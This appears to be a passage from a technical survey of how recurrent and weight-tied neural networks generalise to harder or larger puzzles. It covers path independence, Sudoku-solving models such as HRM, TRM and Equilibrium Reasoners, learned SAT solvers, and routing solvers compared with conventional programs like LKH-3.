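Changing the network design mattered less. Knutson and colleagues also trained a simple equilibrium model, IT-Net, which generalised about as well overall as DT-Net despite its different design and training method. When both were trained only on mazes without loops, IT-Net did better on mazes with loops and DT-Net did better on larger mazes.

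### Path independence

Researchers can also study how a network's state develops without identifying the rule it follows. Anil and colleagues call a network path independent if, for a given puzzle, it ends up behaving the same way from any starting state. Repeatedly replacing a number x with (x + 1)/2 has this property. Starting from 0 gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and starting from 9 gives 5, 3 and 2. Both sequences approach 1. Repeatedly adding 1 does not have this property, because the result depends on the starting number however many steps are taken.

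A path-independent network can't depend on reaching the right state at one particular iteration. If a harder puzzle takes longer, more iterations should bring the network closer to the same result. The network needs recall for this, because if it received the puzzle only through its starting state, which doesn't affect the result, it would give every puzzle the same answer. The contractions of Bear and colleagues guarantee path independence, but Anil and colleagues found that training often produces it without such a constraint.

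To measure path independence, they run a network on two puzzles, swap the final states and run it again. For each puzzle, they compare the original final state z′ with the new one z″:

score = (z′ · z″) / (‖z′‖ ‖z″‖)

The score is 1 if the two states point in the same direction, and Anil and colleagues average it over many puzzles. They also searched for starting states that would make a network go wrong. On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 was 100% accurate, and the search did not reduce either figure. Another network scored 0.32 and was 87% accurate from its usual starting state, but 0% accurate from the states that the search found.

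Across networks with different depths and training methods, those with higher path-independence scores were more accurate when run for many iterations. To test whether path independence causes the higher accuracy, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks. Starting half of the training examples from random noise, or varying the number of iterations, raised both the scores and the accuracy. Penalising the networks for reaching similar states from different starts lowered both.

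Some of the networks trained with random starts ran for only six iterations in training and did badly when tested with six. With more iterations, they were perfect on strings of the training length and nearly perfect on longer ones. A network therefore doesn't have to settle during training to benefit from running longer afterwards.

These experiments support a causal link but don't isolate it, because varying the number of iterations can help in other ways, and a penalty on similar final states may interfere with learning the task.

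More recent evidence suggests that path independence is a poor predictor of which training runs will generalise. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained weight-tied transformers on three tasks that involve combining a string of symbols in order. For each task, they compared 16 runs with the same training method. They used measurements on strings of up to 32 symbols to predict accuracy on strings of 64 and 128.

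The correlation between path independence and accuracy on the longer strings was 0.31, 0.21 and −0.66 on the three tasks. Path independence was not the best predictor of accuracy on any of them. The negative correlation may have arisen because many runs failed to learn that task, and a network that reaches the same wrong answer from every start is also path independent.

The best predictors measured how a network worked through a string. Successful networks solved it from one end to the other, completing a roughly constant number of positions per iteration. When Zhang and colleagues altered the state at one position partway through, the change affected only later positions, as it would in a step-by-step calculation. They argue that measurements taken after a network has settled can't detect such a procedure, because the computation is over by then.

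Even so, a step-by-step procedure can stop working beyond a certain problem size. Zhang and colleagues also trained four networks on 32-bit prefix sums, giving them as many iterations as there were bits. Two solved 128-bit strings with 100% and 96% accuracy, but neither solved any 256-bit strings. Zhang and colleagues attribute this limit to attention, which lets distant positions interfere with one another. The convolutional networks from 2022, which use only local information, can solve 512-bit strings.

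### Correct answers on cycles

A path-independent network can enter a limit cycle, a set of states that it keeps repeating, instead of settling at a fixed point. Anil and colleagues found many mazes on which a network did this and still gave the right answer. The cycles were small, with successive states differing by 0.5% to 1.5% of their overall size. On prefix sums, accuracy was high whether the state settled or cycled, and low when it diverged.

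Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net normally ends up cycling between states. They examined its states from iteration 3,001 to iteration 3,400, using a method that counts separate clusters and loops among the states. Of 100 mazes of size 9×9, DT-Net settled at a fixed point on 15 and alternated between two states on 79. At sizes from 19×19 to 59×59, it never settled at a fixed point and alternated between two states on 88% to 100% of the mazes. On a few mazes, it jumped back and forth between two loops of states.

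None of this affected accuracy, because the output layers can turn many different states into the same picture of a path. PI-Net, by contrast, reached a fixed point on every maze tested but still got some of the 69×69 mazes wrong.

Cycles do matter for stopping rules. Many programs stop a weight-tied network once its state changes by less than a chosen amount per iteration. If DT-Net alternates between two states, the change never falls below that amount and the program never stops, even though the answer is right. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) uses such a rule and modifies the network to limit oscillation around the fixed point.

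Stopping at a fixed point doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model failed on 12.6% of the instances tested. The model had settled on a wrong answer in 11.7% of those failures and had not settled at all in the rest. So for this model, unlike DT-Net, a state that keeps changing is often a sign of failure.

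## How do small recursive networks fare on harder Sudoku puzzles?

Recursive networks, as the term is used here, repeatedly revise a whole answer, using the same weights each time. Small ones can solve more than 99% of Sudoku-Extreme, the collection of very hard puzzles described earlier. They train on puzzles from the same collection, so this is not easy-to-hard generalisation. Tests on puzzles harder or larger than those in training are rarer, and the networks do much worse on them.

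### Two small networks

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million weights, far fewer than a typical language model. It keeps two sets of features, or states, for each puzzle. A low-level module updates its state twice, then a high-level module uses the result to update its own state once. HRM runs this cycle twice and reads an answer from the high-level state. These six updates make up a segment. HRM runs for up to 16 segments, and each later segment starts from the final states of the one before.

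Training compares the answer with the solution after every segment and adjusts the weights immediately. The next segment continues from the same states with the new weights. HRM also learns to estimate whether its current answer is right, so that training can move on to another puzzle early. On Sudoku-Extreme, training uses fewer than two segments per puzzle on average, but testing uses all 16.

HRM saves memory by computing gradients through only the last update of each module. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* justifies this shortcut with a theorem that applies once the states have reached a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objected that the states are unlikely to reach a fixed point in the four updates HRM makes in a segment before using the shortcut.

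Jolicoeur-Martineau's alternative, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), is a single two-layer network with about five million weights in its Sudoku version. It stores a current answer y and a working state z, and updates them in turn for a puzzle x:

z ← net(x, y, z), six times

y ← net(y, z), once

A segment repeats this cycle three times, and training computes gradients through the whole last cycle. TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM. With HRM's gradient shortcut, TRM solved only 56.5%, so the gradient computation accounts for most of the difference. A version with four layers instead of two solved 79.5% with about the same amount of computation. Larger networks can memorise a small training set more easily, which may explain the lower score.

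TRM's score also depends on when training stops. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained it twice with a slightly different method. Its score averaged 88.3% at its best point but fell to 77.3% by the end of training, while its accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising. Anyone training TRM therefore needs a separate set of puzzles to decide when to stop.

Later experiments suggest that HRM does not need separate modules for its two speeds, which its designers modelled on slow and fast activity in the brain. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that a weight-tied transformer with a single state solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM. Merging TRM's two states into one, however, lowered its accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass and colleagues reached 91.2% with a single state in which some features change quickly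 and others slowly. The answer comes only from the slow features, which they argue help to prevent memorisation.

### What a Sudoku-Extreme score measures

The standard training set has 1,000 puzzles and 1,000 altered copies of each. Each alteration, such as swapping two rows that pass through the same boxes, produces an equivalent puzzle. The test set has 422,786 other puzzles from the same collection.

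A high score therefore shows that a network trained on 1,000 hard puzzles can solve hundreds of thousands of similar ones, but not that it could solve harder puzzles.

Scores are also hard to compare if the networks trained on different numbers of puzzles. The Recursive Stem Model has a published score of 97.5%, but it trained on 3.8 million distinct puzzles and used extra computation in testing. When Glass and colleagues trained it on the standard 1,000 puzzles, it solved about 20% of the test puzzles.

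By November 2026, the highest published score on Sudoku-Extreme that Glass and colleagues listed was 99.90%, which leaves little room to distinguish the best methods. Labovich's experiment, described earlier, is closer to a test of easy-to-hard generalisation, and its networks solved far fewer of the harder puzzles.

### Equilibrium Reasoners

Huang and colleagues designed their Equilibrium Reasoners to explain why running a network for longer only sometimes improves its answers. They treat each puzzle as defining a set of attractors, which are states the network can settle into. The network solves the puzzle if it settles into an attractor that gives the right answer, but attractors can also give wrong answers. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting states that lead to it.

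To measure how close a network is to settling, they use the residual, the distance that one more update would move the state. For a puzzle x, a state z and an update f, it is

r(z) = ‖f(z; x) − z‖

The residual is zero at a fixed point. Near a stable fixed point z\*, it also limits how far away the state can be. Suppose that every update there multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, where L is less than one. The distance from z to z\* is at most the distance from z to f(z; x), which is r(z), plus the distance from f(z; x) to z\*, which is at most L times the original distance. Rearranging gives

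‖z − z\*‖ ≤ r(z) / (1 − L)

If L is 0.9 and the residual is 0.01, the state is within 0.1 of the fixed point. For the answer to be right, the fixed point must also give the right digits, with a large enough margin that nearby states give the same ones.

A solver can use extra test-time compute by running for more iterations, which Huang and colleagues call depth, or by restarting from different random states, which they call breadth. They distinguish four kinds of landscape, in which depth and breadth have different effects.

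| Landscape | More iterations | More restarts |
|---|---|---|
| No correct attractor | No benefit | No benefit |
| Both correct and wrong attractors | Help once the state is in the correct basin | Help most, by giving more chances to enter the correct basin |
| A correct attractor with a small or weak basin | Help the state settle once it is in the basin | Help to find the basin |
| A correct attractor with a large, stable basin | Reliably improve the answer | Add a little |

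Each training run starts from a random state and adds a little noise to every update to make correct attractors easier to reach. Random starts also encourage path independence.

### From 2.6% to 99.8%

In the headline comparison, a 64-layer feed-forward network solved 2.6% of the test puzzles and an Equilibrium Reasoner solved 99.8%. The two differ in many ways, and Huang and colleagues also report the steps in between, starting from a 42-layer feed-forward network that also scored 2.6%. An iteration in this table is a whole segment, equivalent to 42 layers.

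| Change, added to those above it | Solved |
|---|---|
| 42 separate layers | 2.6% |
| Two layers, repeated 21 times | 32.6% |
| 16 segments, with a weight adjustment after each | 74.7% |
| Two states updated at different speeds | 76.5% |
| Learned stopping during training | 84.8% |
| Random starts and noise during training | 86.4% |
| 64 iterations in testing instead of 16 | 93.0% |
| 128 restarts | 99.8% |

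Repeating the same two layers raised accuracy by 30 percentage points without adding any computation.

Accuracy also depended on when the weights were adjusted. When training ran all 16 segments but checked only the final answer, the network solved 51.8% of the test puzzles. Checking the answer after every segment but adjusting the weights only once, at the end, gave 47.1%. Adjusting them after each segment gave 74.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest this works better because each segment continues from a state the current weights can reach, whereas a single adjustment at the end relies on states produced by weights that are about to change.

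Moving on from a puzzle early during training can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the stopping rule. Accuracy improved when the network learned to predict whether its answer was right, but fell from 75.4% to 13.6% when training instead checked the true solution and moved on as soon as the answer was correct. Under the second rule, runs shrank to almost a single segment and the network overfitted.

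Reaching the final score of 99.8% takes 8,192 iterations per puzzle (64 in each of 128 runs), or about 344,000 layers of computation. The solver uses the answer from the run with the lowest average residual over its last three iterations. This rule works well for Equilibrium Reasoners, but for the original TRM it can do worse than a majority vote, because TRM sometimes settles on a wrong answer. The residual therefore helps choose the right answer only if training has made stable states likely to be correct.

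Huang and colleagues tested single runs of up to 1,024 iterations, although training had never used more than 16. On a random sample of 2,048 test puzzles, which proved slightly harder than the full set, accuracy rose from 84.3% at 16 iterations to 90.9% at 64, 94.6% at 256 and 96.1% at 1,024. When the network determined when to stop, up to the same limit, it solved 95.3% of the puzzles with an average of 59 iterations, so most puzzles need little computation but a few need far more.

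These results show that the networks generalise to longer computation, but not that they generalise to harder puzzles. The same limit applies to the study's maze results, because the mazes are all 30×30 and their path lengths fall within one range.

The maze experiments offer some support for the attractor account. Random starts and noise raised accuracy from 44.9% to 82.2% on mazes with a single shortest path. On the older mazes with several shortest paths, running trained networks for longer did not help or made them slightly worse. Huang and colleagues argue that listing only one of those paths as the solution prevents a clear attractor from forming.

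### Guessing or gradual refinement?

Ren and Liu examined how HRM arrives at its answers. Averaged over many puzzles, its error falls smoothly from one segment to the next. On a single hard puzzle, the error usually drops to a fairly low level, stays there for many segments and then suddenly falls to zero, or never does. They identified four patterns:

- The state reaches the solution within a few segments.
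- The state stays near a wrong answer for a while and then jumps to the solution.
- The state wanders or oscillates without finding the solution.
- The state settles at a fixed point that gives a wrong answer.

A map of the states around a correct and a wrong fixed point for one puzzle showed that runs starting closer to the correct point found the solution in one or two segments. Runs starting closer to the wrong point stayed there for many segments or permanently.

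A wrong fixed point can score well on a simple measure of error. Ren and Liu counted the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box, so a row with three 7s adds two to the count and a valid grid has a count of zero. Moving from the wrong fixed point to the correct one first raised the count slightly and then lowered it to zero. A method that accepted only changes that reduced the count would get stuck at the wrong fixed point too, though Ren and Liu do not claim that HRM works this way.

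They conclude that HRM's behaviour is more like guessing than reasoning, and that more guesses should help. They tried two ways of producing more guesses. One was to relabel the digits, for example by swapping every 3 and 7, solve the new puzzle and reverse the swap. The other was to run ten versions of the network saved during the second half of training. They then took a majority vote among the answers from runs that stopped within the limit. They also combined these methods with the partly solved training puzzles that had fixed HRM's failures on nearly complete grids.

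| Attempts at each puzzle | Original training | With partly solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved networks | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The gain from relabelling is surprising because the relabelled puzzles are logically identical to the originals, and HRM's training already included equivalent alterations. Evidently HRM had not learned to treat them alike. But the gain doesn't prove that each attempt is a guess. Voting improves many kinds of prediction when mistakes differ between attempts, including the predictions of a solver that works gradually but unreliably.

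Rodrigues and Kang concluded instead that HRM gradually refines a solution while taking account of the constraints. When they set the high-level state to zero at only the first segment, the share of cells that HRM filled correctly fell by about 7 percentage points, compared with 26 when they did so at only the last. Freezing the state after the first segment also reduced accuracy, but freezing it after the eighth made little difference. When they replaced the state with one from another puzzle, the answer shifted towards that puzzle's given digits.

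These experiments show that the high-level state contains a solution that improves over time. They are weaker evidence that it improves gradually, because the figures are averages over many puzzles. If each puzzle had one sudden jump, but the jumps came at different segments, the average would still change smoothly. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the sudden drops that Ren and Liu observed on single puzzles are more direct evidence of how the solution improves.

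Rodrigues and Kang also looked for the features that HRM uses to keep track of the rules. A simple classifier could detect rule violations from the high-level state with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions that the classifier used did no more damage than removing random ones. No one has yet isolated a small set of features that HRM depends on to apply the rules.

HRM and TRM always follow the same path from the same starting state. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (Baek, Jo and colleagues, 2026) instead adds learned random changes to each of the network's updates, so that repeated runs on the same puzzle follow different paths. Taking a majority vote over 20 runs improved accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme.

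### Why some puzzles take so long

A network that stays near a wrong answer may be permanently stuck or only delayed. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied the delays by varying a network's starting state on a fixed puzzle and counting the iterations it needed to settle. Nearby starting states took similar times on easy puzzles, but on hard ones a tiny change could make the network take many times longer, even when both runs reached the same solution.

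A map of these times forms a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at every scale. Lai and colleagues attribute the fractal to transient chaos, in which small differences grow for a while before the system settles. They found the same pattern in Equilibrium Reasoners on Sudoku, TRM on visual puzzles, and two other weight-tied networks on mazes and arithmetic puzzles.

The delays occur near saddle points. A saddle point attracts states from some directions and pushes them away in others, so a state can slow down near it before moving away. When Lai and colleagues decoded the states near these points, they found almost-correct solutions. In Sudoku these were grids with repeated digits, and in mazes they were routes into dead ends.

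A smaller experiment suggests how saddle points arise. Lai and colleagues trained a weight-tied transformer to solve eight equations with eight unknowns, each of which could be 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, many wrong answers were stable fixed points, and the network settled at the nearest one. After about 150,000 training steps, these wrong answers became unstable saddle points, and accuracy rose abruptly. The network could then escape them, but they still slowed it down. The chaos affected only the unknowns that required several steps of elimination, not those that direct substitution could solve.

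More iterations can carry a network past a saddle point, but a network that has settled on a stable wrong answer needs a restart or some other disturbance. Most of the TRM failures described in the previous section had not settled on a wrong answer, so more iterations might help many of them.

Lai and colleagues go further and call such slowdowns an inevitable consequence of hard problems, but their experiments do not establish this. They measure difficulty by the average number of iterations a network needs and calculate the complexity of the pattern from the same settling times. The correlation between the two helps describe how these networks behave, but is not independent evidence that the problem itself makes the delay unavoidable.

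### Smaller and larger grids

*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on grid sizes absent from training. HRM and TRM can't attempt a 16×16 Sudoku, because they learn a separate vector for each digit and have none for 10 to 16. The TRM version that scored 87.4% also accepts only 81 cells.

Their own network keeps a separate set of features for each combination of a cell and a digit, and all ordinary digits have the same starting features. Attention compares the cells with one another for each digit, and the digits with one another for each cell. Swapping two digits throughout a puzzle therefore swaps them in the answer and changes nothing else. This property, called symbol equivariance, removes the inconsistency that Ren and Liu exploited by relabelling. It also lets the network accept new digits without retraining.

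The two-million-weight network, trained on the usual 1,000 puzzles, solved 93.7% of the standard test set in 16 segments and 98.8% in 128. The same increase in segments raised HRM's score from 63.5% to 68.2%, and that of a TRM version that can accept other grid sizes from 71.9% to 79.8%. Even with 128 segments, each of these two solved fewer puzzles than the next-best network did with 16.

The next table shows how the symbol-equivariant network performed at each size after 16 segments. The last column gives the share of empty cells that random digits would fill correctly.

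| Grid | Test puzzles | Solved | Empty cells correct | Random digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 288 | 95.5% | 99.2% | 25% |
| 9×9 | 422,786 | 93.7% | 97.6% | 11% |
| 16×16 | 216 | 0% | 52.0% | 6% |
| 25×25 | 42 | 0% | 31.5% | 4% |

HRM and TRM solved none of the 4×4 puzzles, which are so simple that a small language model solved all of them. HRM filled 29% of the empty cells correctly, barely better than chance, and TRM filled 46%. Freinschlag and colleagues infer that neither network learned the rules of Sudoku. The results may show only that any rules they learned are limited to nine digits and 3×3 boxes.

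The symbol-equivariant network's success on 4×4 grids shows that its method can work at another size, though an easier one. On 16×16 grids, its cell accuracy is far above chance, so some of what it learned still applies, but it is far from solving them. In a puzzle with 100 empty cells, an accuracy of 52% would leave 48 wrong. The 25×25 result is less certain because there were only 42 puzzles. Solving none of them is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

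It is unclear why the network fails on the larger grids, because Freinschlag and colleagues changed several things at once. The larger grids have more cells, more digits and larger boxes, and they may require longer chains of deduction.

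## Do solvers for routing and logic problems work on larger instances?

Learned solvers for routing and logic problems can handle larger instances than those they were trained on, but their solutions usually get worse as the instances grow. Conventional programs still do better on most of these tests. The exceptions are mainly solvers trained on large instances without being given the solutions, and problems that a simple procedure can solve at any size.

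Sudoku comes in only a few sizes, so researchers often study size with two other problems. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a given set of points. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether any choice of true and false values makes a logic formula true. For example, the formula

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

is true if A and C are true and B is false. Each bracket is called a clause, and a formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause true. There is no known method that solves all large instances of either problem efficiently.

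A SAT solver either finds values that work or fails, so the usual measure is the share of satisfiable formulas it solves. Any order of visiting the points is a valid tour, so researchers measure routing solvers by how much longer their tours are than the best known ones:

gap = (tour length − best known length) / best known length × 100%

If the best known tour has a length of 23.12 and the solver's tour has a length of 23.65, the gap is 2.3%.

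### NeuroSAT

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT on random formulas with 10 to 40 variables, each labelled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with a node for each clause, each variable and each variable's negation. Each clause is linked to the variables and negations it contains. In every iteration, each clause node updates its features using those of the nodes linked to it. Each variable or negation node then does the same, also using the features of its opposite. This is called message passing. As in the convolutional maze solvers, the weights are shared across nodes and iterations, so the network can run on formulas of any size for any number of iterations.

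The training formulas came in pairs that differed by a single "not", one satisfiable and the other unsatisfiable, so the network couldn't rely on crude statistics such as the number of clauses. After 26 iterations, it classified 85% of unseen 40-variable formulas correctly.

Selsam and colleagues found that the network usually predicted "satisfiable" only after its variable nodes had separated into two groups, one for true and one for false. Reading off these groups gave a correct solution for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, even though the training data included no solutions.

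NeuroSAT solved under 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in 26 iterations, and 25% in four times as many iterations. It also solved 85% of a set of satisfiable formulas that encoded puzzles about small graphs, though it had not been trained on formulas of this kind.

NeuroSAT cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, because it keeps searching for a solution. It was also far less reliable than conventional solvers, which could already handle practical problems with millions of variables. Selsam and colleagues saw no obvious way for NeuroSAT to beat those solvers.

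### Harder formulas of the same size

The number of clauses per variable strongly affects how hard a random formula is. In 3-SAT, every clause contains three variables or their negations, and each clause rules out one eighth of all possible assignments of values. A random formula with N variables and M clauses therefore has on average

2ᴺ × (7/8)ᴹ

satisfying assignments. For 100 variables, this average is about 5 trillion with 300 clauses but only about 220,000 with 427, out of roughly 10³⁰ possible assignments.

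Large random 3-SAT formulas are almost always satisfiable below a critical ratio of 4.267 clauses per variable and almost never above it. Well below this ratio, solutions are plentiful and easy to find. Well above it, a search program tends to reach contradictions quickly, which makes it easier to prove that there is no solution. The hardest formulas are near the critical ratio, where any solutions are rare and the program may search for a long time before a wrong guess leads to a contradiction.

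The density also determines how much harder a problem gets as it grows. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, measured this for a related problem, colouring a graph with five colours so that linked points differ. They counted the passes a conventional search program made over the graph. With 12.5 links per point on average, the number of passes levelled off as the graphs grew. With 13 links, it grew almost in proportion to the number of points. With 13.5, just below the critical density of 13.669, it grew faster than any fixed power of the number of points.

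### Learned SAT solvers against classical ones

Skenderi and colleagues compared NeuroSAT and a successor, QuerySAT, with classical methods on random formulas around the critical ratio. QuerySAT, which *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) introduced, tries out an assignment at every iteration and uses its score to update the network's state. The score allows each variable to take any value between 0 and 1. For the clause (A or not B or C), it is

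V = 1 − (1 − a) × b × (1 − c)

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The loss is the sum of −log V over all clauses, so training needs no stored solutions. Skenderi and colleagues trained NeuroSAT with this loss too, because it did much worse when they trained it to reproduce a stored solution. A likely reason, as with mazes that have several shortest paths, is that only one of many correct solutions was stored.

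The networks trained on formulas with 16 to 256 variables. In testing, they ran for two iterations per variable, because a small fixed number was not enough for larger formulas. The table shows the share of satisfiable formulas that each method solved. In 4-SAT, every clause contains four variables or negated variables.

| Solver | 3-SAT, 16–256 variables | 3-SAT, 512 and 1,024 | 4-SAT, 16–256 variables | 4-SAT, 512 and 1,024 |
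|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 71.1% | 47.5% | 15.3% |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 89.6% | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 95.3% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| Focused Metropolis Search | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 95.2% | 98.6% |

The last two methods involve no learning. Simulated annealing changes variables at random and gradually stops accepting changes that break more clauses. Focused Metropolis Search picks a random broken clause and may change one of its variables.

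QuerySAT generalises to larger formulas better than its low ranking suggests. Its 3-SAT score fell by about three points, slightly less than simulated annealing's. Its 4-SAT score fell by nearly seven points, while simulated annealing's fell by about one. NeuroSAT's scores fell much further, which shows that running for more iterations is not enough to generalise to larger formulas.

These scores are biased in favour of Focused Metropolis Search. Skenderi and colleagues counted a formula as satisfiable only if one of their methods solved it, and Focused Metropolis Search, including some longer runs, found most of the solutions. This bias has less effect on the comparison between the networks and simulated annealing.

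They also estimated the highest ratio of clauses to variables at which each method can solve very large formulas. For 3-SAT, this was 3.8 for NeuroSAT, 4.1 for both QuerySAT and simulated annealing, and 4.2 for Focused Metropolis Search. The differences were larger for 4-SAT, which has a critical ratio of 9.931. NeuroSAT reached 8.1 at most and QuerySAT 9.1, compared with 9.5 and 9.8 for the two classical methods. A benchmark that includes only 3-SAT can therefore make learned solvers look more competitive than they are.

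The networks were also slower. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, NeuroSAT took 15 seconds on average and QuerySAT took 134 seconds, while each classical method took about two seconds.

Some of the difficulty may come from message passing. *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (2025) argues that hard formulas require information from many distant nodes to pass through a few links, which adds to the inherent difficulty of SAT.

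Networks can also assist conventional solvers. *GraphBench* (2025) describes networks that choose the best solver for a formula or guide a solver's decisions. A guided solver can still prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, because the network affects only the order of the search. Language models can also write solver programs.

### Tours through thousands of points

There are two common ways to train a routing network. In supervised training, a conventional program first finds very good tours for many small instances, and the network learns to predict which pairs of points those tours connect. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own tours, and training makes the shorter ones more likely.

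Some networks build a tour one point at a time. Others score every pair of points, and a separate procedure joins high-scoring pairs into a tour. Many solvers then apply a classical method called 2-opt, which removes two links and reconnects the tour the other way if that shortens it. These solvers' results therefore depend partly on conventional search.

*Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) tested solvers on points placed uniformly at random in a square. The table shows the solvers' average gaps. The first four solvers were trained only on 100-point instances. BQ-NCO and LEHD build a tour point by point, while DIFUSCO and MaskCO score pairs of points. ResizeCO, the paper's own solver, was trained further on larger instances, and LKH-3 is a conventional program.

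| Solver | 500 points | 1,000 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BQ-NCO | 1.2% | 2.3% | 24.0% |
| LEHD | 1.5% | 3.1% | 27.3% |
| DIFUSCO | 3.3% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| MaskCO | 4.0% | 8.1% | 362.3% |
| ResizeCO | 0.3% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| LKH-3, fastest setting | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The solvers trained only on 100-point problems all did worse as the number of points increased, but by very different amounts. At 10,000 points, BQ-NCO and LEHD did about as well as always going to the nearest unvisited point, which typically gives a tour around 25% longer than the shortest possible. MaskCO's tours were more than four times as long as the best known ones, although a version trained on 500-point problems produced tours only 5.5% longer than the best known.

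Points also get closer together as their number increases, because the square stays the same size. The average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour falls from about 0.05 of the square's width with 100 points to 0.005 with 10,000. Distances that small are rare in the training data of networks trained on 100 points.

*Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank-Wolfe* (2026) reports a much smaller loss. On 1,000 points, its network trained on 100 points produced tours averaging 25.28 in length, compared with 25.03 for a network trained on 1,000. But the best tours in Davidovitch and colleagues' test set of that size averaged 23.12. If the two test sets are similar, both networks' tours were 8% to 9% longer than the best ones, so the network trained on 100 points lost little partly because the one trained on 1,000 wasn't very good either.

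### Remedies for larger routing problems

One remedy is to focus the network on each point's surroundings, which change less than the whole map as instances grow. Davidovitch and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention also uses links between nearby points. Both attended most to near neighbours on 100 points, but only the modified transformer still did so on 1,000.

Another remedy is to divide a large problem into small ones. A solver called GLOP starts with a rough tour and repeatedly improves short stretches of it, so its networks only handle a few points at a time. Its gap was 3.2% at 500 points and 5.3% at 10,000. We would expect this slow growth if the subproblems stay the same size, though improving short stretches can leave mistakes in the overall shape of the tour.

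*Improving Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) adapts the input instead of the solver, using a learned projection to bring test instances closer to the training distribution without retraining the network. On 33 instances from TSPLIB, a standard collection, with 1,000 to 85,900 points, the average gap was 3.9%. Four earlier learned solvers had gaps of 11% to 65%. These instances differ from the usual training data in size and layout.

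After learning from solved 100-point instances, ResizeCO instead continues training on larger ones, without needing their solutions. For each larger instance, it generates several tours, shortens them with 2-opt and adjusts its weights to favour the tours that end up shorter than the group's average. This is not strictly easy-to-hard generalisation, because the network trains on instances as large as those in the test. But it avoids the most demanding part of training on large instances, which is finding good solutions to learn from.

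The gap at 1,000 points rose from 0.8% to 3.2% without this extra training, and to 2.7% without the training on small instances. Training on large instances evidently works best when the network can already solve small ones.

### Comparison with LKH

LKH-3 shortens a tour by repeatedly replacing links, and can replace several at once. It remains the better choice for most of the travelling salesman problems tested. At 10,000 points, its fastest setting took 5.6 minutes to solve the 16 test instances, with a gap of 0.1%. ResizeCO, starting from its 100-point model, took 43 seconds, with a gap of 4.0%. Giving it 15 minutes reduced the gap only to 3.7%.

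In one comparison, ResizeCO did slightly better than the fastest LKH-3 setting on instances with 1,000 points, starting from a model trained on 500. It reached a gap of 0.11% in 17 seconds, while LKH-3 reached 0.14% in 23 seconds. ResizeCO ran on a graphics processor and LKH-3 on a single processor core, so these times do not show which method needs less computation.

The strongest result for a learned solver is on a delivery problem in which vehicles with limited capacity start from a depot. On instances with 10,000 customers, ResizeCO took about 23 seconds each and produced routes that were on average 0.06% shorter than the reference routes, which HGS, a leading conventional program for this problem, found in four hours per instance. HGS did not prove its routes optimal, so shorter routes could exist. When HGS ran for only about a minute per instance, its routes were 0.8% longer than the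 reference. ResizeCO started from a model trained on 100 customers and was then trained further on 1,000 and 10,000.

### Clustered points

Most routing networks train on evenly scattered points, whereas real addresses cluster in towns. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference matters for tours with two or three separate costs, such as time and money. The solver returns a set of tours with different trade-offs. The set's score, the hypervolume, measures how much of the range of possible costs those tours improve on, and the gap is how far this score falls below that of a method based on LKH.

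Liu and colleagues took two solvers trained on 50 evenly scattered points and tested them on clustered ones. The gap widened as the spread of the clusters increased.

Their other results suggest that clustering does not always make solutions worse. On problems with 200 points and two costs, one of the solvers had a gap of 2.3% when the points were evenly scattered and 2.1% when they were clustered. The gap was also smaller on three other uneven layouts.

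Training on deliberately difficult instances improved the solvers. The method for generating these instances starts with evenly scattered points and moves each one slightly in the direction that makes the solver's tours worse. Adding these instances to the training data, along with extra training on the trade-offs that the solver handled worst, reduced one solver's gap on 100 clustered points from 1.4% to 0.06%. The new training data did not include the clustered layouts used in the test.

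### Textbook algorithms

Networks generalise to larger inputs much better on problems that have efficient algorithms. The CLRS-30 benchmark covers 30 textbook algorithms, including methods for sorting, searching graphs and finding shortest paths. Researchers train networks on inputs with at most 16 items and test them on inputs with 64. They can also supply the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints, so that the network learns to imitate the algorithm step by step.

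*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reached an average score of 96.64%. It stores features for every pair of items. To update the pair (i, k), it combines the features of (i, j) and (j, k) for each other item j, much as a shortest-path program checks whether going through j is shorter. Without hints, it did better on most tasks and generalised better to inputs of up to 256 items, so imitating the textbook's steps is unnecessary and can even be a disadvantage.

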